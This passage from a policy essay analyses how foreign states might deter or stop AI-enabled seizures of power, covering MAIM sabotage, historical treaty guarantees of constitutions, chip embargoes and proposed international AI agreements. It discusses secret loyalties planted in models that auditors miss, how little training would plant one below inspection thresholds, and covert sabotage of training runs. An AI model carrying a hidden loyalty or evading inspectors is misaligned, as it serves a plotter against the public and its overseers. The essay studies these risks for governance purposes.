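In both years the result depended on a few Russian commanders who hesitated, and a foreign government could at most hope to influence them. If obedient machines had surrounded the parliament in 1991, the intercepts would have helped Yeltsin little, and the United States would have had to attack the machines to stop the coup.

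### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known plan for attacking a rival's AI is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if the project threatened its survival. Since every leading state would expect this, none would openly try to dominate the others through AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that this deterrence already exists between the AI superpowers and needs no treaty to work.

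A state can watch for such a project by spying on developers' messages and staff, and by using satellites to find large data centers. It can also demand inspections under threat of sabotage. If it sees a dangerous project, it can choose among increasingly severe responses, such as those in the escalation ladder Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
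| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data center or its power plant |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data center or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centers, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They expect the early steps to be enough in most cases. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim might not recognize a covert attack. Data centers would also be difficult to defend. Nobody can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long, during which a rival could sabotage it.

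### Objections to MAIM

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) into three claims, using the example of an American lead. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. The second is that China is willing to delay American development by at least six months through sabotage. The third is that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, so MAIM has about a 25 percent chance of working as described.

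A main objection is that AI development has no clear line that a state must not cross. A nuclear attack is a single event, but the United States could enlarge its training runs gradually and never give China an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to clarify their escalation ladders in advance. Delaney adds that an unclear line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which airspace violation would lead NATO to shoot down a plane, but it is more cautious than it would be if NATO never fired. A small cyberattack could also show where the line is before anything worse happened.

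China might also hold back because it expected to catch up by stealing or copying American models, or because it feared retaliation. If China did attack, the United States might think it was bluffing, or carry on in hardened or widely scattered data centers. Delaney replies that most computing power is still concentrated in a few places and that protecting it would take time, and the delay might let China catch up.

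Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later insisted, in an article answering critics, that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" (quoted in Patell and Guest 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). If they are right, a state can't safely rely on its rival's promises and has to consider sabotage, but that wouldn't show that sabotage would work.

### Seizures that would not trigger sabotage

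MAIM addresses two dangers: a state trying to dominate all others and a state losing control of its AI. A president who used AI to close the legislature, but kept the country's treaties and made no new attempt to dominate other states, would create neither danger. Delaney's version has the same limit, because it applies only if China expects to stop being a great power or expects its ruling party to fall, and an American self-coup would not by itself lead to either.

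MAIM would still prevent some domestic seizures as a side effect, because sabotage that stopped a country from building superintelligence would also stop any seizure that needed it. But taking over one's own country probably requires much less capable AI than dominating a nuclear-armed rival, since the plotter has to replace or deceive soldiers and officials at home but doesn't have to overcome another country's nuclear weapons. AI capable enough for a domestic takeover but not for dominating a rival would not trigger sabotage under MAIM.

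A seizure might not involve a project that a rival would find suspicious. Training a powerful new model takes a huge data center, but a plotter could use existing models on ordinary commercial computers and change only whose instructions they follow. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave ordinary AI services alone, which is sensible for avoiding war but would also protect a plotter who used them. Delaying the next model's training by six months would not stop someone who already had a good enough model.

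### Why a rival might fear the new ruler

A rival might still care about a seizure that changed nothing abroad, because the new ruler could change foreign policy later. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure other states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. In what they call the type shift problem, a country's intentions can change when its leaders do, or when the same leaders gain more power, so evidence of good intentions today is little help in predicting how the country will behave once it has a decisive advantage.

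Several of the proposed reassurances depend on domestic limits on presidential power, such as giving Congress more say over a first strike or more oversight of secret weapons programs. These limits make it harder for one person to order an attack. A president who seized power would remove them, so a rival that had felt reassured by them would have good reason to feel less safe, even if the president repeated every earlier promise.

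In a simple model in their appendix, a state must choose between starting a preventive war and trusting a rival that is about to gain a decisive advantage. War is harmful, but being attacked by a rival with that advantage is worse. Under their assumptions, the state should fight if it thinks the chance of such an attack is greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being attacked. A seizure of power can therefore lead to war just by raising the state's estimate of that chance.

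States have sometimes gone to war because they feared a rival's growing power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop its development, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take such a risk again if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very fast.

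They also warn that each side could believe it was stronger, because AI is harder to count than missiles. One side might even enter a crisis unaware that a hidden cyberattack had crippled its forces, so sabotage meant to avoid a war could start one.

### When intervention would be worth the cost

A small calculation brings these considerations together. Like the earlier ones, it is an illustration with invented numbers. Let L be the rival's loss if the new regime replaces the lawful government. Let r be the chance that the rival's action prevents the seizure, and K the cost of acting, including the risk of war. The rival acts if

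L × r > K.

| Loss (L) | Chance of preventing the seizure (r) | L × r | Cost (K) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 50 | Stays out |
| 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 50 | Acts |
| 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 50 | Stays out |
| 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 100 | Stays out |

With r at 0.3 and K at 50, the rival acts only if L is above about 167. L depends on what the rival thinks of both governments. Suppose the rival would lose 500 if an all-powerful neighbor attacked it. If it sees a 10 percent chance of such an attack under the lawful government and a 50 percent chance under the new ruler, L is 200, and it acts. If it sees a 40 percent chance under the lawful government and the same 50 percent under the new ruler, L is only 50, and it stays out. A rival that deeply distrusts the existing government therefore has less reason to defend it.

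Even a willing rival will often fail. If it detects only half of seizures in time, and its action works in 30 percent of those cases, it stops 15 percent of seizures. It also has to be confident that a seizure is really happening. When L is 200, a rival that acts on a false alarm loses 50 and gains nothing, so it should wait until it is more than 83 percent sure, although waiting makes it more likely to act too late.

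A 15 percent chance of being stopped from abroad would still deter the plotter in the earlier example if his chance of success at home were 85 percent, but not if it were 99 percent. He would also have to know about the risk to be deterred, and a rival planning covert sabotage has reasons to hide it.

### What a rival could notice, and what it could do in time

The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup had to telephone commanders across the country, which gave the NSA calls to intercept. An AI-enabled seizure would need fewer such conversations. Satellites that can locate a data center can't show whose orders its models follow. A foreign spy inside an AI company could learn more, but one who could only question a model would probably miss a secret loyalty, as the auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiments usually did.

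Open preparations for a self-coup would be easier to see. A president might replace the officials who control access to military AI, or order developers to remove a model's ability to refuse his instructions. But these steps can have innocent explanations, and a foreign government would have to distinguish an attempt to seize power from an ordinary dispute over who commands the armed forces.

Once the seizure had begun, a rival's cyberattack on the data centers running the AI loyal to the plotter might work quickly enough to stop the seizure. The attack would be much less useful if the plotter had copies of the AI in many places, or if military robots carried their own models. It could also disable systems that the seizure's opponents needed.

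Visible sabotage could even help the plotter. South Korea's President Yoon failed in 2024 partly because the public saw no new North Korean attack. A foreign cyberattack during a constitutional crisis would give a president the emergency Yoon lacked, and officers who had been ready to disobey the president might support him instead. Sabotage would then make the seizure more likely to succeed, so no value of L would justify it.

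Exposing the plot would cost a rival much less than sabotage. If it found a secret loyalty in another country's AI, it could tell that country's legislature or publish the evidence. If exposure cost 5 and had a 10 percent chance of preventing the seizure, it would be worthwhile whenever L was above 50, compared with 167 for sabotage. Many people would distrust an accusation from a hostile government, so the rival would do best to publish a test that anyone could repeat. It would still face Odom's trade-off, because publication might reveal its spy or its method. It might also decide that a hidden flaw in the other country's AI was too useful to disclose.

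### Which ruler a rival would prefer

A rival will often have priorities other than preserving the lawful government, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. In 1993 Clinton wanted Yeltsin's help in removing nuclear weapons from Ukraine and Russian troops from the Baltic states. The National Security Archive concludes that the Clinton administration expected any alternative to Yeltsin, even an elected one, to be less cooperative. The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, said there was "no choice" but to back Yeltsin, and argued that his defeat would probably have returned the communists to power and caused more bloodshed.

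Soviet leaders had taken a similar view of an American president twenty years earlier. Richard Nixon had negotiated arms limits and better relations with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. When Congress investigated Nixon's abuses of power in the Watergate affair, Soviet leaders tended to see the investigation as an attack on those policies by his enemies. Although the two countries were still rivals, they sympathized with Nixon because they could bargain with him. But they had no means of keeping him in office, and he resigned in August 1974.

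Governments also worry that any change of leader may bring someone worse. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* explains why American officials stayed loyal to Gorbachev as his position weakened. Robert Blackwell, then the senior American intelligence officer covering the Soviet Union, recalled their reasoning: "if you undermine Gorbachev, you won't get Yeltsin; you'll get a successful coup."

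A rival could instead hope that a seizure would leave its competitor weak and divided, since internal conflict might slow the competitor's AI research and distract its armed forces. But disorder in a nuclear power also endangers other countries. On August 1, 1991, less than three weeks before the Moscow coup, President George H. W. Bush warned against "suicidal nationalism" in a speech in Kyiv, even though the breakup of the Soviet Union would remove America's main rival. A weakened ruler with powerful AI might also be more tempted to use it abroad.

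Plotters can exploit these preferences by offering the rival concessions. The Soviet plotters of 1991 promised to keep their country's treaties, and a future plotter could offer much more, such as freedom to act in a disputed region. In the calculation, a concession worth 34 to the rival would reduce L from 200 to 166, just enough to keep it from acting. A large enough concession could make the rival prefer the plotter.

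Such a bargain would be hard to enforce, because a ruler who has escaped legal limits at home can also break promises abroad. The stronger the ruler's AI, the less the rival could do about a broken promise. A farsighted rival might therefore prefer a lawful opponent whose legislature and courts slow it down. The cases of Nixon and Yeltsin suggest that governments give more weight to the agreements they can get now. But foreign leaders already knew both men well, and they would have no such history with a general or company executive who had just seized power.

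### Allies that supply the chips

Allies could put pressure on a new American ruler without attacking anything, because American AI depends on foreign suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Any one of these countries could cause serious shortages by itself.

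The chips a ruler already had would keep working under an embargo. Suppose a country imports all its AI chips and its stock normally doubles every year. A month after imports stopped, it would have 94 percent of the chips it would otherwise have had, after six months 71 percent, and after a year half. A seizure that took hours or days would be over long before the shortage mattered.

Supply disputes in other industries have had faster effects. China restricted exports of several rare-earth metals and magnets in April 2025, and in May Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets. That October, China blocked exports from the Chinese plants of the chipmaker Nexperia after the Dutch government took control of the company, and within weeks Honda cut production in North America. Unlike a car factory, which needs new parts every day, a data center can run for years on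 the chips it has.

An ally could act much faster against chips on its own territory by cutting off their power. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke a promise not to threaten other states. In principle, the host could do the same in response to a seizure of power within the United States. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a sufficiently powerful state might take the chips back by force, and a plotter could keep the most important work in domestic data centers.

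An embargo would therefore work mainly as a sanction, and would deter a plotter only if the threat were credible. Taiwan and South Korea would struggle to make it credible because they rely on American military protection and could not easily punish whoever controlled that protection. The United States could also retaliate by withholding the light sources, made in San Diego, that ASML's most advanced machines contain.

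These countries have even less influence over a seizure in China. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China, and American export controls already restrict the best chips. These governments can't threaten to cut off products they already withhold, though they could offer to allow sales if a seizure failed.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States make more AI chips at home, so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off its supply. TSMC already produces advanced chips in Arizona. As more of the supply chain moves to the United States, foreign governments would have less to withhold from a president who had seized power.

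## Treaties in which foreign states guaranteed a constitution

A state that guarantees another country's constitution by treaty may have a legal right to decide who governs there, unlike a state that sabotages a rival's data centers or withholds chips. These treaties are the closest precedents for an agreement that would let outsiders check who holds power inside a state.

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years War in 1648, was an early model. Its parties promised to defend the settlement, including the constitution of the Holy Roman Empire, against anyone who broke it. An injured party had to try negotiation or legal action first. If three years passed without a result, the other parties had to take up arms alongside it. *The Mutual Guarantee of the Peace of Westphalia* traces the influence of these clauses on treaty law and European diplomacy up to the late eighteenth century.

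### Sweden, 1721 to 1772

After Charles XII died in 1718, Sweden's parliament ended absolute monarchy. Under the constitution of 1720, the king governed through a council in which he had two votes and no veto. Sweden was losing a long war with Russia at the time. In the 1721 peace treaty of Nystad, Russia promised to stay out of Sweden's internal affairs, especially the succession and the constitution, and to stop others from interfering.

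Munch Petersen (1997) reports that Sweden insisted on this promise because it feared that Tsar Peter the Great would back a rival claimant to the throne. Anusik (2013), in *Monarchistyczny zamach stanu Gustawa III z 19 sierpnia 1772 r*, writes instead that Russian diplomats imposed the clause. It did not stop Russia from interfering in Swedish politics. Within two years Peter's envoy was bribing members of parliament, and for decades Russian governments claimed that the clause gave them a right and a duty to uphold the constitution of 1720.

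Peter reportedly said that republics were less dangerous neighbors than monarchies, and Sweden with a powerless king was nearly a republic. For a time, Russia's interest in a weak Sweden helped preserve the limits on the king. When Frederick I tried to expand his powers in 1723, Russian bribes and a naval demonstration helped his opponents, though Munch Petersen thinks an alliance between two Swedish parties did more to defeat him.

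Denmark and Prussia later promised to help Russia preserve the Swedish constitution. In March 1765 the British envoy in St. Petersburg described a secret article that required Denmark to act with Russia in Sweden "entirely, though not openly" (his letter appears in *Secret Diplomatic History of The Eighteenth Century*).

France wanted a strong Swedish king as an ally. Gustav III was in Paris when he inherited the throne in 1771, and the French government promised him 10.5 million livres in overdue subsidies and another 1.5 million a year, which it would pay to him directly. In Stockholm the Caps, a party that Russia funded, took control of the government. In early August 1772 they began drafting a treaty in which Russia would guarantee Sweden's liberties.

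According to Anusik, Gustav's circle was encouraged by events in the guarantor states. Russia and Prussia were occupied with Poland, and the fall of Denmark's chief minister had made Danish intervention less likely. The British envoy in Stockholm, Sir John Goodricke, discovered the plot and warned the Caps, but his evidence was too vague to support a charge against the king. The government ordered another regiment to the capital. Gustav heard that the Caps would arrest him when it arrived, so he acted first. On August 19 he won over officers of the guard and arrested the council without bloodshed. Two days later, with troops surrounding the meeting, parliament accepted the constitution he had written.

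This was an obvious breach, but none of the three guarantors intervened. Oakley explains that Russia was still at war with the Ottoman Empire, that Russia and Prussia were both deeply involved in Poland, and that Denmark could not act alone and readily accepted Gustav's assurances of peace. *Reign of Gustavus III, 1771–1792* adds that Denmark and Prussia held back at a hint from the Russian empress, Catherine II.

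Foreign states struggled to organize even a joint protest. Roberts (1964), in *Great Britain and the Swedish Revolution, 1772–73*, describes how Denmark refused to join a Russian declaration until it knew what Britain would do. Britain opposed the declaration, and King George III saw no reason to take part when no treaty required him to. Russia's own declaration came late, which Roberts blames on its foreign minister's laziness. Over the next nine months, the crisis twice nearly caused a general European war, but Gustav kept his new powers.

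Having three guarantors added little protection because Denmark and Prussia would not act without Russia. The guarantee's failure later harmed Russia too. Gustav gradually departed from his own constitution, and in June 1788 he attacked Russia without parliament's consent. *Absolutystyczny zamach stanu w Sztokholmie w 1789 r* recounts that some of his officers revolted over this. He still took full power in 1789.

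### Poland, 1768 to 1793

In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, nobles elected the king, and under a rule called the *liberum veto* a single deputy could break up a session of parliament. The standing army was limited to 24,000 men, and the state could fund little more than half of them. *The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in Eighteen-Century Alliance Treaties* (Kordel, 2017) shows that Russia, Prussia and Austria repeatedly promised one another to preserve these arrangements, which they called Polish liberties. Prussia hoped to take Polish territory, Russia wanted to control the whole country, and Austria mainly wanted to please Russia. In a secret article of 1764, Russia and Prussia agreed to use force against any attempt to change the Polish system.

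Poland was not a party to those promises, but in 1768 it signed a treaty that made Russia the guarantor of both its constitution and its territory. Parliament accepted the treaty under pressure, with Russian troops in the country and four leading opponents already deported by the Russian ambassador, Nikolai Repnin. From then on, Kordel writes, any political reform needed approval from St. Petersburg.

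The promise to protect Polish territory lasted four years. Many nobles rebelled against Russian domination, and the Ottoman Empire went to war with Russia. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took about a third of the country. Russia and Prussia justified the partition by citing Poland's anarchy, which their own treaties had helped preserve.

Reformers got another chance when Russia and the Ottomans went to war again in 1787. The constitution of May 3, 1791, abolished the *liberum veto* and made the throne hereditary. Its supporters passed it in a single day, while many opponents were still away for Easter and with troops posted around the royal castle. Opponents therefore had some grounds for calling it a coup, although parliament kept its power to make laws.

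Russia made peace with the Ottomans in January 1792. That spring a group of Polish magnates formed the Targowica Confederation, which denounced the new constitution as despotism and asked Catherine, as guarantor of the old one, to restore it. One of its leaders, Seweryn Rzewuski, was among the four men Repnin had deported in 1767. Nearly 100,000 Russian troops invaded in May. Prussia had signed a defensive alliance with Poland in 1790 but refused to help, and the Polish king gave up in July.

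The magnates expected Catherine to restore the old order and leave the country intact. Instead, Russia and Prussia agreed on a second partition in January 1793 and used bribes and soldiers to make a parliament at Grodno ratify it. A third partition ended the state in 1795.

Russia could act alone because it was the treaty's only guarantor, and nobody else had the authority to say that it was abusing the treaty. The treaty also defined a breach far too broadly. The definition covered a parliament reforming the state as well as a king taking unlawful power, and Russia punished the parliament's reforms.

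### Cyprus, 1960 to 1974

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960. Greek Cypriots made up about four fifths of the population, and many had wanted the island to join Greece, which Turkish Cypriots feared. The constitution therefore divided power between a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice president, each with vetoes.

In the Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus promised to respect its constitution and not to unite with another state. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the country's independence and the basic articles of its constitution. If the treaty was broken, the three had to consult each other. If they could not agree on joint action, each could act alone, but only to restore what the treaty had established. The treaty did not specify whether such action could include military force.

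The constitution broke down within four years. In November 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed 13 amendments that would have removed the vetoes and other protections for Turkish Cypriots. Fighting began in December, and Turkish Cypriots stopped taking part in the government. Each side blames the other for this. Cyprus had no lawful way to change the basic articles, so even a reform that both communities wanted would have needed the guarantors' consent. Turkey prepared to invade in 1964 but stopped after US President Lyndon Johnson warned that NATO might not defend it if the Soviet Union responded.

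On July 15, 1974, the military government of Greece, one of the guarantors, organized a coup against Makarios. Greek officers in the Cypriot National Guard carried it out and installed Nikos Sampson, who supported union with Greece, as president. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London to propose joint action. Britain had troops at its bases on the island but refused. A House of Commons committee concluded in 1976 that Britain had the legal right, the moral obligation and the military capacity to intervene.

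Turkey invaded alone on July 20. Three days later the Greek military government collapsed and Sampson resigned. The speaker of the Cypriot parliament became acting president, as the constitution provided. At that point Turkey could plausibly say it had reversed the coup. But after talks failed in August, it attacked again and took more than a third of the island. The number of Greek Cypriots who lost their homes was 160,000 or more. In 1983 Turkish Cypriot leaders declared a separate state, which only Turkey recognizes, and the island is still divided.

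Turkey's right to act alone let it respond within five days of the coup, which the guarantors of Sweden's constitution never managed. But Turkey could also decide for itself how far to go and when to leave, because the treaty limited the purpose of an intervention but did not give anyone the authority to decide when that purpose had been achieved. On the day of the invasion, the UN Security Council demanded the withdrawal of foreign troops not present under international agreements. That wording let Turkey argue that its soldiers were there lawfully.

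### Central America, 1907 to 1934

The Central American republics of Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua tried a guarantee without military force. Their governments often helped exiles overthrow one another, and a war in 1907 led the United States and Mexico to arrange peace talks in Washington. At the talks, the five republics agreed not to recognize any government that came to power by coup or revolution until freely elected representatives had reorganized the country under its constitution. They also created a court to settle their disputes. Like members of modern organizations with democracy clauses, each ruler was partly protecting his own position.

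The exception for reorganized governments soon mattered. In January 1917 Costa Rica's war minister, Federico Tinoco, overthrew the president, then held an election and introduced a new constitution. Guatemala and El Salvador recognized him that year. The United States, which had not signed the treaty, refused, and Tinoco lost power in 1919 after protests and an armed revolt.

The treaty was already failing for another reason. Nicaragua had sold the United States the rights to build a canal, and the court ruled that the deal violated the rights of Nicaragua's neighbors. Nicaragua rejected the rulings and withdrew from the treaty in 1917. The United States kept its canal rights, and the court closed the following year.

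A new treaty in 1923 was meant to close the loophole Tinoco had used. Its signatories would refuse to recognize a president, even after an election, if he had led the coup, was a close relative of a coup leader, or had held a cabinet post or high military command shortly before the coup. The United States was again not a party, but announced that it would follow the same rule.

For several years the rule seemed to work. Emiliano Chamorro seized power in Nicaragua but resigned in 1926, after a year in which his neighbors and the United States refused to recognize him. Non-recognition was only part of his problem, because he was also fighting a civil war. The clearest success was in Guatemala in December 1930, when General Manuel Orellana gave up power within weeks of his coup after the United States refused to deal with him.

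The treaty broke down a year later over a coup in El Salvador. Officers overthrew President Arturo Araujo in December 1931, and his vice president and war minister, Maximiliano Hernández Martínez, took over. Martínez said he was the lawful successor, but the 1923 rule excluded him because he had been war minister. His government also argued that El Salvador had never fully accepted that part of the treaty.

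Martínez waited out his diplomatic isolation. In January 1932 his army put down a peasant uprising and killed at least 10,000 people, which won him the support of landowners who feared communism. The other republics had little to gain from isolating a neighbor who was firmly in control. Costa Rica and El Salvador announced at the end of 1932 that they were leaving the treaty. The other republics recognized Martínez in January 1934, the United States followed, and he ruled until 1944.

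The first promise lasted about ten years and the second about eleven. Having five members and a detailed definition of a breach made little difference once a ruler could survive without recognition. In practice, the force of non-recognition depended heavily on the United States, which could also withhold loans and arms. The 1923 treaty also required its members to keep their bans on presidential re-election. Within three years of its collapse, the presidents of Guatemala and Honduras had both extended their terms.

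### Timing, bribes and weak neighbors

Gustav III and the Polish reformers both took advantage of a Russian war with the Ottomans. A plotter who can wait will act when the guarantor is busy elsewhere, even if that happens only one year in ten, so guarantees deter patient plotters less than the guarantors' usual strength would suggest. Adding more guarantors helps only if the same crisis is unlikely to distract them all, as Poland distracted both Russia and Prussia in 1772.

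Other states can also buy a protector's cooperation. In 1771 Austria agreed with the Ottoman Empire to seek protection for Poland's independence in a future peace treaty, and accepted a first payment. Kordel notes that Austria never ratified the agreement, and the next year it took more than 80,000 square kilometers of Poland. Prussia likewise was Poland's ally in 1790 but took Polish territory in 1793.

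A guarantor that prefers its neighbor weak may be reliable against an ambitious king, as Russia was in Sweden in 1723. But it will also oppose reforms that would help its neighbor defend itself. The people who rely on such a guarantor then look like its agents. In Poland, "Targowica" is still a word for treason. In Sweden, Gustav told parliament after his coup that foreign gold had helped to enslave it. He had accepted French money himself, but the Caps' dealings with Russia made the accusation believable.

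A treaty could avoid some of this by protecting a country's own procedure for changing its constitution instead of particular institutions. Since 1766, Swedish law had required all four estates of parliament to approve any constitutional change at two successive sessions. Gustav's coup would have violated a guarantee of that procedure, which would still have allowed lawful reform. The Polish vote of 1791 would have been a harder case, requiring an impartial judge.

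The treaty also has to settle how many guarantors must agree before any of them acts. As an invented example, suppose there are three guarantors who decide independently. Each has a 40 percent chance of being willing and able to respond to a real seizure, and a 10 percent chance of wanting to misuse the treaty for its own purposes.

| Who must agree | Chance of a response to a real seizure | Chance of misuse |
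|---|---|---|
| Any one guarantor | 78% | 27% |
| Two of the three | 35% | 3% |
| All three | 6% | 0.1% |

Requiring two guarantors to agree cuts misuse by about 90 percent and the chance of a response by more than half. If two of the guarantors always follow the third, as Denmark and Prussia largely followed Russia in 1772, all three rules give a 40 percent chance of a response and a 10 percent chance of misuse.

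In Cyprus, a rule that all three guarantors must agree would have let Greece veto any response to its own coup. If the agreement of two had been enough, Turkey would have needed Britain's consent. Britain might have refused, in which case Sampson might have stayed in power, or it might have agreed on condition that Turkish troops leave once the constitution was back in force.

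## What international AI agreements would do to the risk

The treaties on Sweden, Poland and Cyprus dealt with who could lawfully govern a country. Proposed oversight agreements, which would limit the development or use of advanced AI or open it to inspection, deal mostly with chips and models. They are meant to prevent a war over AI or a loss of human control over it. Such an agreement would still change the odds of a seizure of power, because it would let foreigners look inside some AI projects and give them ways to stop a project.

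### Four designs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Developers could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A joint technical body could read the training code and data and test the finished model. Owners would have to keep every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in registered facilities.

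Either inspector could refuse a training run, and the technical body could pause one. The United States and China would form the governing council, and each could veto its decisions. If a state kept breaking the rules, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military strikes.

MAIM's threats of sabotage don't require a treaty, but rivals could negotiate rules for them. They would agree in advance which projects count as a bid for dominance, leave large data centers exposed to attack, and perhaps install off switches under joint control. Inspectors would visit the largest projects to see how capable their AI was becoming. Any state able to carry out its threat could stop a project, but the agreed grounds for stopping one would be that it endangered other states.

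The philosopher William MacAskill's *An international project to develop AGI*, published by Forethought in January 2026, sketches a joint project of democracies. Nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would hire one or more companies to build AGI. They would ban other training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project permitted them. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which principles the AI must follow or when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

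Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. MacAskill expects many of these details to be wrong and offers them to give critics something specific to discuss.

Another proposal from 2026 would put most of the world's frontier computing power under an international body, at a few remote, closely watched sites. The body would develop AI there and let member states run it for approved purposes, while monitors watched everything that passed between the AI systems and the outside world. The body could cut off any state that broke the rules. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could also switch off chips without the body's agreement, and states with the means could bomb the sites as a last resort. Members could therefore stop the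 body if someone took control of it.

### What inspectors would catch

Nobody has tried any of these designs, so the table contains judgments, not results.

| Design | Secret loyalty | Exclusive access | Permitted AI diverted to domestic control | Automation of the armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Sometimes, in training runs large enough to report | Partly: it limits new models, but not who uses existing ones | No | Unlikely: military sites may get lighter inspection |
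| Negotiated MAIM | Unlikely | Only in a project that threatens other states | No | Only as a threat to other states |
| Joint project | Probably, in the project's own models | Partly: several governments share access, but the public does not | Unlikely: there is a promise but no inspection | Partly, through votes on releasing models |
| Shared compute body | Probably, in models it trains | Partly: states share access, but a few people in each may control it | Often, if monitors can tell abuse from ordinary policing | Partly, but not in machines that carry their own chips |

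The draft treaty would help against secret loyalties mainly by giving inspectors access to training data, since checking the data worked far better than questioning the model in Lamerton and Roger's experiments. But planting a loyalty may take very little training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for every word fragment in the data, so someone could retrain a 100-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion word fragments before reaching 10²² operations, the level at which inspectors become involved.

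The draft treaty would prevent anyone from lawfully training a far better model in secret. It would do less about strong models that companies have already trained but not released. Scher and colleagues focused on training because, when they wrote, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence. They acknowledge that AI able to automate much of its own development would also require controls on its use. Such AI is now much closer, since Claude already leads a sizable share of Anthropic's AI research.

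Misuse of permitted AI is harder to catch because the machines may be doing nothing unusual. Under the draft treaty, monitors have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one, so that check would not catch a president who used an old model to search the messages of judges and officers. MacAskill's text includes a commitment not to use AI to persecute people, but it provides no inspectors to check compliance. The shared compute body's monitors would at least see the requests, though they would have to decide which were lawful police work.

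Armies would probably demand exemptions. Scher and colleagues expect military and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of their data centers, so they would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. A drone with one small chip would also fall well below the treaty's limit of 16 H100s. If a rival noticed thousands of such drones, it would prepare to defend itself against them, but it might not ask whether they would obey an illegal order at home.

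### How an agreement could lower the risk

An agreement can take away a leader's best excuse for merging laboratories, hiding models from the legislature or automating the army quickly, if inspectors confirm that the rival is not racing. This works only if people other than the leader learn the inspectors' findings. Under the draft treaty, the American and Chinese governments receive all the information, but their legislatures and courts have no right to it. A president could therefore keep a reassuring report secret and go on warning about China.

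Inspections would also bring outsiders into projects that might otherwise employ only carefully chosen staff. The draft treaty allows American and Chinese auditors to work inside selected high-risk organizations. A foreign auditor does not depend on the host country's president for a career and is harder to intimidate than an employee. The auditor's own government might still keep quiet about a plot, for example because the plotter had offered it concessions.

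Requiring several governments to agree would restore some of the vetoes that AI removes. In MacAskill's project, an American president who wanted to change the AI's principles so that it obeyed him would need the support of five other founding members. MacAskill expects each member to demand such checks because it fears losing power to the others. He also thinks it unlikely that most leaders in a group of democracies would want authoritarian rule at the same time.

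The halt itself may be the draft treaty's strongest protection. Scher and colleagues argue that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could control superintelligence, and that a halt would give governments time to prepare for it. They also suggest that leaders could make progress against power concentration a condition for lifting the restrictions. The halt would prevent a seizure that needed superintelligence, but not one that existing models could support.

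### A game of trust and a leader's private gain

Katzke and Futerman use a simple game to argue that states could agree not to race toward superintelligence. Each state chooses between restraint and racing without being sure what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each result is for the first state.

| First state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
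| Race | 2 | 1 |

(The first version of the paper prints the 2 and the 0 the other way round. That would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts the text.)

Neither state has a reason to start racing if both hold back, but neither wants to stop alone once both are racing. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even when the other holds back.

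Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is at least as good as racing when q is at least 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect, because a race would be much worse than joint restraint.

Their model treats each state as one actor that wants to survive. But they also argue that a race could give a few people inside the state enormous power, and some of those people may be the ones who decide whether to race. As an illustration that goes beyond their paper, suppose the leader gets a private gain, g, from racing. Racing is then worth 1 + q + g to the leader, who holds back only if

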